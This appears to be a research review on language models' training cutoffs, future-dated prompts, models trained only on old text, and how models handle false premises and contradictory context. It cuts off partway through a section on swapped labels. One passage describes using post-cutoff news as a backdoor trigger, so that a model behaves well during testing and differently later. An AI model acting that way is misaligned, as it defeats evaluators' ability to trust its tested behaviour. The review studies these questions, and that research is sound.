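A test with dates after the training cutoff depends on knowing that cutoff, and a single date only roughly describes a model's training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish the cutoff that developers report from the *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that the model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well different models predicted each version. The month with the lowest error is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

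For models trained on a collection called the Pile, that month was March 2020, the date of the collection's copy of Wikipedia. For several newer models, it was years before the reported cutoff. Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training data. New collections of web pages contain much old text, because old pages and old copies of pages stay online. Software meant to remove duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly. One set of models had no pages from Wikipedia's own site in its training data but still learned Wikipedia text from copies on other sites.

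Van Adrichem and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B and got an effective cutoff of May 2019, although its training data runs to December 2023. They present the tense test as the more accurate of the two. It is better at finding where the data ends, but Cheng and colleagues were measuring which version of Wikipedia a model matches most closely. That can be the 2019 version even if the training data includes many articles from 2023.

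A post-trained model's knowledge can drop off at more than one date. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates. On a scale from 0 to 2, its answers averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model was first trained on data up to early 2023 and then on a more limited selection of later data.

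Refusals make the cutoff harder to find because an assistant may decline to discuss events covered in its base model's training data. Models' reports of their own cutoffs are also unreliable. OpenAI lists July 2024 as the cutoff for gpt-oss-120b, but the model itself gave September 2021, and its answers in Pęzik and colleagues' test got worse starting with events from September 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

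Even when the training text has a strict cutoff date, a model's knowledge of events declines gradually near that date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that in models trained on historical text, the prediction error for descriptions of events starts to rise shortly before the cutoff as well as after it. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training text contains much less about the last few months before the cutoff than it would if it ended later. An event unfamiliar to the model may therefore be either recent or obscure, and researchers who want text that is clearly from after the cutoff should use text dated well after the stated date.

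### Headlines and stories from after the cutoff

An earlier paper, *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price and colleagues, 2024), examines whether models can tell past headlines from future ones. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. If a model can recognise news from after its cutoff, somebody could train it to behave well on everything available during testing and differently when later news appears in its input. No direct follow-up on this use of headlines is known.

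A model could sort headlines in this way without inferring when they were written. Later headlines contain names and events that were not in its training data, and that unfamiliarity might be enough to separate them. To rule this out, a test would need obscure headlines from before the cutoff and headlines from after it that mention only familiar people.

In *Time-R1*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) gave models the headline and summary of real *New York Times* articles published between August 2024 and February 2025 and asked for the month. The accuracy score was exp(−0.1 × error in months), so an error of seven months roughly halved it. The researchers had trained their own 3-billion-parameter model on dated news, including invented articles set in the test months. They report that it did better than DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 200 times larger.

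However, the test period is only seven months long. If the articles are spread evenly over it, always answering November 2024 would never be off by more than three months and would score about 0.85 for accuracy. A model can therefore score well by identifying only the approximate period the questions cover. Its score has to beat that of the constant answer to show that it can date individual events.

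Liu and colleagues also had models write news for a given future month without a starting headline, which is close to what a prompter wants from a future-dated page. They scored each invented item by its similarity in meaning to the closest real item from that month, and again report that their model did best. But a vague item about trade talks or an election will resemble real news from almost any month. Comparing the same items with real news from an earlier year would show whether the model was forecasting or only writing typical news.

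The closest thing to a test with a whole future-dated text used stories. In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) tested ChatGPT, a post-trained assistant despite the word "base" in the title. In 2023, when OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of the training data, they asked it about events of 2022. One prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked who was most likely to win. The other gave the same list but asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times. The table shows how often ChatGPT-4 named the real winner.

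| Award | Winner | Direct question | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Post-training explains part of the difference, because the story seems to have gotten around a learned reluctance to predict. When Pham and Cunningham asked directly about Best Actor, ChatGPT-4 made no prediction in almost half the runs and gave several names in another 26 percent. When it named one person, it chose Smith 19 times out of 26.

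The model may also have read about the ceremony, which took place in March 2022. Its 100 percent success rate for Kotsur is suspiciously high for a prediction made half a year in advance. Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking about things nobody could have predicted from earlier data, such as lottery numbers and the teams in a basketball final four, and ChatGPT got them wrong. Its poor result on Best Picture also suggests that it wasn't simply remembering the ceremony. But when Pęzik and colleagues tested a later version of GPT-3.5, which also had an official cutoff of September 2021, its answers got worse in two steps, in September 2021 and in April 2022. A small amount of text from after the cutoff could help a model with a famous ceremony but not with a lottery.

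The results for economic data were weaker. ChatGPT-4 refused to forecast inflation directly, so Pham and Cunningham asked for a speech set in October 2022 in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the US central bank, lists the figures for the past year. On average, the figures were close to what consumers had expected in a survey and further from the real inflation rate. They were no more accurate one month after the cutoff than eleven months after it. When the speaker was instead an unnamed economist addressing a class of students, the figures were mostly wrong. The choice of speaker therefore affected the accuracy of the figures, as it should if the model is predicting what a particular kind of source would write.

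Pham and Cunningham then told the model, truthfully, that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. This should have raised the inflation figures, but Powell's figures came out lower and less accurate. A prompter who adds a true fact about the intended world relies on the model to work out its consequences, and here the model failed to.

A story can also be a forecast, though. Someone writing a realistic scene about the 2022 awards in late 2021 would probably let a favourite win, and a good predictor of that writer would do the same. Reading the prompt as fiction reduces accuracy most when the story needs something a forecast wouldn't contain, such as a disaster or a surprising discovery. Forecasters have continued to use fictional prompts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes one for a film script set the day after an event, in which two well-known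 forecasters discuss whether it happened.

A model that projected the world forward from its cutoff should predict events soon after the cutoff better than distant ones. *FOReCAst* (2025), a set of forecasting questions, shows no clear advantage for earlier events, and performance was often flat or uneven over time. This is consistent with a model relying on general knowledge of how such questions turn out, but the questions about later years may also have been easier.

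### A test with whole documents

No known published experiment gives base models complete documents dated after their training cutoff and checks whether they forecast, repeat the present or write fiction. Hubinger and colleagues ran informal tests with future dates, but they used post-trained models.

The experiment would be fairly cheap. The Pythia models have a cutoff of September 2020, so there are now six years of real news to compare their output with. Researchers could take ordinary articles from 2023, cut each in half, and have the base model write many continuations. They would run each article with its real date, a date before the cutoff, a distant date such as 2050, and no date. A base model with a cutoff after 2023 would serve as a control, provided that its training data excluded these articles.

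The possible readings lead to different continuations of an article dated 2023:

| Reading | Verb after "In 2022 there" | Facts in the continuation | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from a real future | past | plausible changes since 2020 | news article |
| Present-day text with a wrong date | present or future | officials and prices of 2020 | news article |
| Fiction | past | changes that serve a plot | scenes, dialogue or satire |
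| Prompt or test | either | few or none | instructions or questions |

The verb can't distinguish a forecast from fiction, so researchers would also need to measure the other columns. They could measure form by adding up the probabilities of many typical next lines, such as a news agency's credit or a notice that the text is satire. Measuring a single line would be misleading, as with the AI author in the GPT-3.5 example. To score the facts, they could check the model's claims about elections, prices and deaths against what happened, and against a simple forecast that nothing would change after 2020. Only claims more accurate than that forecast would show that the model had used the date to predict a later world.

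The dates should cover many years, because text-davinci-002's judgements of articles changed irregularly from one year to another. Some articles should also contain a detail that conflicts with the date, to see whether that detail changes the continuations.

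## Models restricted to the past, by training or by instruction

Researchers can take a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier and test it on the events of 1941. The attack on Pearl Harbor is improbable given that training data, but it happened, and archives hold thousands of pages about it. A prompter can therefore give the model a real report from 1941 instead of an imitation, and compare the continuation with what people went on to write. Nobody can yet make this comparison for a model's version of 2050.

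Developers can restrict a model to the past by training it only on older text, and users can tell an ordinary model to ignore what it has learned about later years. Much of the work on both approaches comes from finance, where researchers want to test forecasting methods on past data. A modern model that "predicts" the stock market crash of September 2008 may be reproducing it from its training data, a problem known as *lookahead bias*.

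### Twelve models with yearly cutoffs

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The text came from a filtered collection of web pages, sorted by the year a crawler downloaded each page.

A page downloaded in 2015 can't contain news from 2016, but it may date from the 1990s. If the 2015 model gives an answer that was correct in 2012, the cause may just be the age of its training pages, as with the ordinary models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

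To check the cutoffs, Yan and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted 10,000 news headlines from each year. The 2020 model's error began to rise around 2020 and kept rising, and the other models showed the same pattern around their own cutoffs.

Yan and Tang's *DatedGPT*, a conference poster on the same models, reports a more specific test. After "The winner of the 2020 U.S. presidential election is President-elect", the 2020 model assigns "Joe Biden" a probability of 38.3 percent. In a sentence about the top concerns for the US economy in 2020, it assigns "COVID" 26.4 percent. The poster also charts the other eleven models but gives numbers only for the 2020 model.

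These two figures measure memory. The name COVID dates from February 2020, so the 2020 model must have been trained on pages from that year. The two sentences test the earlier models differently. A model with a 2019 cutoff could have inferred that Biden was a likely answer, since he was a leading candidate and nobody calls a re-elected president "President-elect", but it could not have inferred the name of a disease that had no name yet.

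For an earlier model, a low probability for "COVID" shows only that the disease wasn't in its training data. Its continuation would be more informative. If the 2018 model continues with "tariffs", it has probably treated the sentence as a serious statement about 2020. An invented catastrophe would suggest that it had treated the sentence as fiction. Collecting these continuations from all twelve models would be inexpensive.

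### Models of the early twentieth century

Other developers have used much earlier cutoffs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) presents a model about half that size, trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1913. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, researchers at the University of Zurich have built a family of 4-billion-parameter models called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

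Levine and colleagues measured the improbability, in bits per byte of text, that talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. Improbability rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Differences in style probably explain little of the rise, since all the descriptions come from the same feature, but new vocabulary may explain more.

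This confirms that later events are improbable for talkie, but it doesn't show how the model accounts for them. A description of the Moon landing could be equally improbable for a model that treats it as a news report and for one that treats it as a magazine story. Telling these apart would require comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sources.

An experiment with computer code comes closer to showing what such a model does with a text whose origin it can't explain. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text several short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for another. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, one model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example in the prompt, and the models did far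 worse than equivalent models trained on web text. Still, a predictor evidently doesn't need a plausible account of a text's origin to continue its pattern. That would help someone who wants more text in the same form, but not someone who wants the model to infer what else is true in the world that produced the text.

Keeping later information out of these models is difficult because old books can have modern introductions and archives can misdate documents. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Pearl Harbor would therefore be a poor test for this model, and the Moon landing might be a better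 one.

In an online discussion of Ranke-4B, vintermann and DGoettlich (2025) considered the same risk. DGoettlich, one of the developers, said the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible. The team also checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it.

Post-training can also bring in later knowledge. Yan and colleagues used a modern model, Llama 3.3 70B, to find and remove time-sensitive examples from general instruction data, which removed between 19 and 39 percent of each dataset. One such example asked for the script of an episode from the seventh season of *Friends*, which reveals that the series lasted at least seven seasons. But Llama also wrote the answers in their financial training examples, and it may have been trained on text about how those stocks performed. Levine and colleagues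 used recent Claude models to judge and converse with talkie, and after this training the smaller version wrote in the numbered lists of modern web articles. The base versions are therefore better suited to studying prediction from an earlier date.

### Telling a model to forget

An instruction is much cheaper than training a new model. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three assistants that their memory ended on December 31 of a certain year and that they must assume they had never learned anything later. The assistants were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and they answered three kinds of question:

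- **Facts that changed.** The model should name the US president as of the cutoff, not the current one. The average success rate was about 82.5 percent over 675 questions.
- **Words that changed meaning.** With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70 percent over 303 words.
- **Consequences of later events.** With a cutoff in 2018, the model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should know nothing of the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. The success rate was about 19.2 percent over 689 questions.

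The figure for word meanings is less impressive than it looks. Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the model's definition shifted, even slightly, from its original answer toward the old meaning relative to the new one. Random changes in wording would pass this test about half the time.

The low figure for consequences is the most relevant to conditioning. The Olympics question never mentions the pandemic, so the model has to infer that the date it learned depends on an event it should ignore. Anyone who prompts a model with an altered world relies on it to make such inferences, because no prompt can list every consequence of a change.

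Two models trained to reason before answering did better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50 percent, compared with 13 to 20 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. But asking a model to reason can make it do worse. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, added "Let's think step by step" to one of the same instructions. They also tried having the model state its cutoff in a short sentence, then recall relevant facts with their years. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer to the questions about consequences.

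| Model | Instruction alone | With step-by-step reasoning | With cutoff and facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning leads a model to retrieve facts from after the cutoff. This would make sense for a text predictor, because once GPT-4o has written that a pandemic delayed the Games, that fact is part of the text it is continuing. A sentence in which the model declares its cutoff should make such retrieval less likely, because the text that follows is then more likely to come from somebody who respects the cutoff.

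Success rates depend heavily on the questions and the answer format. With the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14 percent of these questions in Gao and colleagues' test and on 57 percent in Asai and colleagues'. The later test included only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. So the difference between methods within one test is more informative than any single percentage.

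Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 named historical events had occurred, with a cutoff between zero and nine years before the event. The basic instruction worked 67 percent of the time when the cutoff was in the year of the event and 75 percent when it was nine years earlier. Their combined method averaged 89.5 percent. Since the correct answer was always "No", a method that made the model more likely to answer "No" to any question would also have scored well. Including events from before the cutoff would have tested for this.

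#### Leakage in four tasks

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the most varied test of such instructions, a benchmark that uses four tasks to measure *temporal leakage*, the use of information from after the cutoff. In the stock task, the model predicts a large technology company's share price a year ahead, and an answer within 3 percent of the real price counts as leakage. In the event task, leakage means giving the exact date of a disaster, election result or other surprise after the cutoff. Both tasks score only the cases that the model remembers when no cutoff applies. The other two tasks ask the model for facts about a Wikipedia topic or for notable computer science papers, using only what was available at the cutoff.

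Each cell below gives the leakage rate when the prompt only sets the date, followed by the rate when it also forbids using later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
| Event, cutoff a week before | 67.3% → 38.0% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Event, cutoff a year before | 12.1% → 3.5% | 27.9% → 1.9% | 86.1% → 71.7% |
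| Wikipedia facts | 12.5% → 10.2% | 19.8% → 20.8% | 13.8% → 14.0% |
| Computer science papers | 82.0% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 80.5% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

The explicit instruction helped a lot with share prices, hardly at all with Wikipedia facts, and not at all with papers. Asking a model afterwards whether it had used later information, and having it try again if it had, often worked better. For events a week after the cutoff, this brought Gemini's rate down to 20 percent and Claude's to 2.7 percent. The models all date from 2024, so newer ones may do considerably better.

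The stock results may be close to perfect for GPT-4o and Gemini, since some forecasts made without knowledge of the real price would land near it by chance. If their errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 percent, about 6 percent of them would fall within 3 percent of the real price. But the two models differed when Liu and colleagues compared each forecast with those of human analysts. Gemini's average distance from the analysts hardly changed with the instruction, going from 78 to 85, while GPT-4o's rose from 72 to 491. A few absurd numbers could account for much of that rise, but GPT-4o evidently avoided the remembered price without reasoning like a well-informed person at the cutoff date.

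The event questions also contradict their own cutoffs. One asks on which day the cruise ship Costa Concordia hit the Italian coast in an accident that killed 32 people, which nobody could have asked before the accident. (The cutoff in the printed example is two weeks after the accident, presumably by mistake.) Liu and colleagues count only a refusal to answer as correct, but a text predictor has good reason to answer, because the question is strong evidence that the supposed date is wrong. This may partly explain why leakage was highest with a one-week gap, since dates are more often wrong by a few days than by a year.

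The papers task, by contrast, probably misses some leakage. A model may list a paper from early 2014 that was little known at the time because it became famous in 2018. The model has then used later knowledge, but the paper passes the test if it appeared before the cutoff.

### Why an instruction leaves the contradiction in place

A model with a 2018 cutoff would ordinarily predict that the Olympics will take place in 2020, because nothing in its training data points to a delay. The training data of a model with no such cutoff includes thousands of pages about the delay, and an instruction to forget them doesn't remove their effect on the model.

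The instruction also shows roughly when it was written, because nobody in 2018 would have told a writer to ignore the events of 2019. A predictor that reads it should therefore infer that a later author wants somebody to pretend not to know about those events, and predict what a person or an assistant would write while pretending. People are also bad at ignoring what they know. Psychologists have found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was.

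Showing the model what looks like a genuine page from 2018, with no command, might work better, because such pages are common in its training data. The instruction experiments don't test this. They also all use post-trained assistants, so they are better evidence about how well assistants follow a certain kind of order than about how a base model would continue an old newspaper. The year named in a system prompt had little effect on verb tense in many of van Adrichem and colleagues' models, which also suggests that a stated date often doesn't affect everything that should depend on it.

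### Filtering as a way to set a condition

Hubinger and colleagues suggest removing from the training data any documents that contradict the prompt. This extends the first method from dates to other conditions, such as a world in which alignment research is much more advanced. A model that has never read those documents has less reason to infer that the prompt is fiction or a forgery.

A date is probably the easiest condition to set by filtering training data, because a cutoff removes an event together with everything that followed from it. Other filters leave traces of what they remove. If developers deleted every page that mentions COVID, the data would still include pages about empty airports and a "2020" Olympics held in 2021. From these, a capable predictor might infer a common cause much like a pandemic. Because filtering only removes text, it also can't supply the papers, conferences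 and careers that a more advanced field would have produced.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model will learn to predict the filter. In their terms, the filter is part of the camera, so a model trained on pre-1931 text might have learned either that nobody has yet written anything later or that later text exists but never reaches it. Both fit the training data equally well, but they lead to different predictions when a prompt is dated 1941. A model of the first kind can treat the page as genuine text from the future. For a model of the second kind, a genuine page from 1941 could never have passed the filter, so the text is more likely to be a novel or forecast from before 1931, or a page with the wrong date.

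Filtering the training data to 1930 therefore makes prompts from 1930 ordinary, but may not help with prompts from 1941. Later text that leaks through the filter could make this worse. If the data contains almost nothing from after 1930 but mentions the United Nations, that is some evidence that an imperfect filter selected it. Nobody seems to have tested whether talkie or any similar model infers this.

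An early cutoff can improve safety because a hidden dangerous AI is less likely to have existed in earlier years, but it can also make the model much less capable. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than a twentieth of what was available for the Olmo 3 models. The text is also of lower quality because all of it comes from scans. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Talkie also did worse on standard tests than an identical model trained on web text, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, which they thought would be enough for a model about as capable as the original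 ChatGPT.

A cutoff only a few years back would exclude much less text. Yan and colleagues' post-trained models averaged 40.1 percent on a set of benchmarks when their training data ended in 2013 and 42.7 percent when it ended in 2024. This small difference doesn't show how much a system meant for research would lose without that decade of data, because all twelve models scored around 25 percent on a test of academic knowledge with four answer choices, no better than guessing. Each model took about 2,000 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, and a laboratory that wanted a frontier model with an earlier cutoff would have to pay for a second full training run.

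## Experiments on false premises, contradictory evidence and model size

Most prompters can't retrain a model to fit the situation they want it to predict from, so they have to prompt an existing model with text that conflicts with what it has learned. Larger models have learned more and may be more likely to reject implausible text, which would make conditioning harder as models improve.

The experiments only partly support this worry. Larger assistants reject impossible requests more often, but they still accept many plausible falsehoods, and training can matter more than size. Larger models are also better at following text that contradicts what they learned, when given enough examples.

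### Three responses to a false claim

Suppose a prompt contains a news report that France moved its capital to Lyon in 2019. A model could respond in three ways:

- **Rejecting the claim.** The model writes that the capital is Paris, or continues as if the report contained a mistake.
- **Continuing from the claim while representing it as false.** The model writes about the new ministries in Lyon, but internally it still represents the move as untrue, much as a novelist does when writing alternative history.
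- **Adopting the claim.** The model predicts from a world in which the move took place.

Conditioning requires the model to adopt the supplied claim as true, but a single answer can't show that it has. If a report names Lyon as the capital of France, a model that treats the report as alternative history will also answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital. Asking about something the report doesn't mention, such as the location of foreign embassies, helps a little, although a model writing consistent fiction would put those in Lyon too. Most studies only count how often a model's answer agrees with the supplied claim, so their figures combine cases where the model adopted the claim with cases where it only continued the fiction.

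Refusing to answer is also easily confused with rejecting a claim. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports tests of false premises in prompts of increasing length. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0 percent at 2,000 tokens to 89.6 percent at 128,000, and Sonnet 5's reached 78.8 percent at 512,000. Counting every refusal as a rejection would make both models look much better at spotting falsehoods in long prompts, although they had often only stopped answering.

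### Questions with false premises

*Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) defines a false-premise question using the example "How many eyes does the sun have?", which assumes that the sun has eyes. It reports that language models usually contain the knowledge that such premises are false but still can't handle the questions built on them. Answering such a question is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted its premise.

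That work introduced a set of questions called FalseQA. According to *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), half of its 4,730 questions have false premises and the other half are ordinary questions built from the same templates. Without the ordinary half, a model could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. FreshQA, another set from 2023, combines false-premise questions with questions about facts that change over time.

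*CREPE* (2022) found false premises in 25 percent of the real questions it examined from online forums. Forum training data therefore probably contains many replies that correct the premise and many that answer the question as asked. Which kind a base model trained on this data predicts should depend on the type of page it seems to be continuing.

Users complained that GPT-3 gave realistic answers to nonsense questions. Willison's *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* passed on a suggested fix, which was to start the prompt by saying that the answer to any nonsense question is "yo be real". In an ordinary list of questions and answers, every question gets an answer, so a text predictor should supply one even when the question makes no sense. The added instruction makes rejections a normal part of the list. GPT-3's original answers are therefore little evidence of whether it could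 recognise nonsense.

#### Impossible requests and invented names

The clearest recent evidence on model size comes from requests for computer code. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports how often 17 models made up an answer when they should have objected. Some requests were impossible in theory. An example would be a request for a program that can tell whether any other program will ever finish. The four models with up to 7 billion parameters made up an answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the eight models with 14 to 32 billion and 32 percent for the five models with at least 80 billion.

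Other requests named software packages that sound real but don't exist. When the invented packages were for two popular programming languages, even the largest models wrote code using them 85 percent of the time. The correlation with model size was weaker and not statistically significant.

The difference makes sense because a model that understands why a program is impossible can reject every request for one, but nothing in its training data contradicts an invented package name. The name is only missing from the data, as are real packages that are new or obscure. An invented headline from 2030 about an election or a new company is more like an invented package name than an impossible program, so a larger model may have little basis for rejecting it.

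Models of similar size can also differ widely. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 false-premise questions. The model invented an answer to 69.1 percent of them. The reported gaps imply rates of about 26, 13 and 7 percent for comparable models from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. The on-device model declined only 0.7 percent of a separate set of 150 answerable questions.

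#### BullshitBench

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, contains 100 questions that combine real professional terms in ways that make no sense. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results for 88 configurations of AI assistants. Three models graded each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition of the problem, or acceptance. At least two of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2 to 91 percent.

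Arena found that larger models tended to do better among those with published sizes, but there were large exceptions:

| Assistant | Total parameters | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 3% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 300 billion | 4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 397 billion | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 91 percent. Anthropic's models had improved quickly, from 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 37 percent. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. More reasoning before answering didn't reliably help and made several families of models worse. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever problem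 it is given. These results don't include models released since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Ashita Orbis' pseudonymous critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the test mixes recognising nonsense with a habit of refusing to engage. The objection is fair, because an assistant that points out the problem and then tries to guess what the user meant has recognised the nonsense but may get only partial credit. The critique's statistical evidence, a correlation above 0.95 between a model's score and how often the model agrees with any top scorer, is weaker. The top scorers push back on most questions, so a model that often agrees with them must also push back often, which gives it a high score.

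*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that a system gets worse at general question answering when it checks a question's assumptions poorly. A developer therefore has to choose how readily an assistant objects, and the score depends on that choice as well as on the model's knowledge.

### Passages that contradict what a model learned

Other experiments test whether a model repeats a false answer from a passage it is given. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model called T5 to answer questions using a retrieved passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the model is asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

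They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers).

A ratio of 1 means that whenever the model gave one of the two answers, it was the remembered one. The ratio rose with model size on every test set, across models with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The models also often gave a third answer. Their confidence was lower with the altered passage in 64 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the test set, which suggests that they detected the conflict, although they had no means of reporting it.

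The size effect may depend on how Longpre and colleagues trained the models. Each training question came with a single passage from an imperfect search system, so a model that had memorised the answer sometimes did better by ignoring the passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) describes a system trained with several passages per question. Even when the answer was altered in every passage, its memorisation ratio was below 3.6 percent on one set of questions and 8.5 percent on another. Longpre and colleagues also found that training on altered passages made reliance on memory negligible.

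However, more recent work supports a size effect. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) reports that larger models stay closer to what they learned, on both factual questions and code. The models strongly resisted false claims about countries' capitals but were more flexible about Olympic winners, which they had learned less well.

#### How far the supplied value is from the truth

The best way to test whether models weigh improbability is to vary how improbable the false claim is. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this in *ClashEval*, with 1,294 questions and six assistants. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from news stories by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved dates by up to 100 years, and replaced names with increasingly silly ones, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

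The table shows how often each assistant gave the document's answer.

| Assistant | Document wrong, own answer right | Document right, own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

All six assistants followed correct documents much more often than wrong ones. They adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the truth, and more often when their confidence in their own answer had been low. Most of the developers haven't published these models' sizes, so the table can't show an effect of size.

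Repeating a slightly wrong figure isn't necessarily a failure to weigh improbability, because most documents are accurate. If a share *e* of documents contains an error, and an erroneous document gives the particular value *v* with probability *q*, then

P(v is true | document gives v) ≈ P(v) × (1 − e) / [P(v) × (1 − e) + e × q].

Suppose *e* is 2 percent and *q* is 1 percent. If the model gave a dose of 45 milligrams a probability of 5 percent before reading the document, it should be over 99 percent confident of that dose afterwards. If it gave 300 milligrams a probability of 0.001 percent, it should end up only about 5 percent confident. An ideal reader would therefore accept many moderate errors and reject extreme ones, which is roughly what Wu and colleagues found.

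Individual answers were less consistent. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine as 20 milligrams, while the reference answer was 30. It adopted 45 when the document gave that figure but rejected 3, 12 and 300, although 12 is closer to its original answer than 45 is.

Another printed example lists 49.45 seconds as the correct Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require an average speed of about 730 kilometres per hour. GPT-4o adopted a document's figure of just over eight minutes. This counts as an extreme error in the test, but it is much closer to a time a person could skate. Distance from the reference answer is therefore an imperfect measure of how implausible a claim is.

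Later assistants can still be misled. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that call for its own knowledge fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction. The form of the evidence also matters a lot. In earlier studies the paper cites, models kept their remembered answer 47 percent of the time against a swapped name, but followed the supplied text 96 percent of the time when it was fluent.

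*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which supplied text was less persuasive about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted persuasion better than its popularity did. An ideal predictor should be easier to persuade about facts that change over time, because a report of a new prime minister is much more believable than a report of a new boiling point for water. The finding is a problem for anyone who wants to use future-dated prompts, because a page from 2030 will contradict a model's training data mostly on facts that change over time.

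### Examples with swapped labels

In a third kind of experiment, the prompt contradicts the usual meaning of a word. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with swapped labels, such as positive film reviews labelled "negative" and negative ones labelled "positive". They then asked the models to label new reviews and scored the answers against the true labels. A model's accuracy would stay at its usual level if it ignored the swap and fall close to zero if it followed the swap perfectly.

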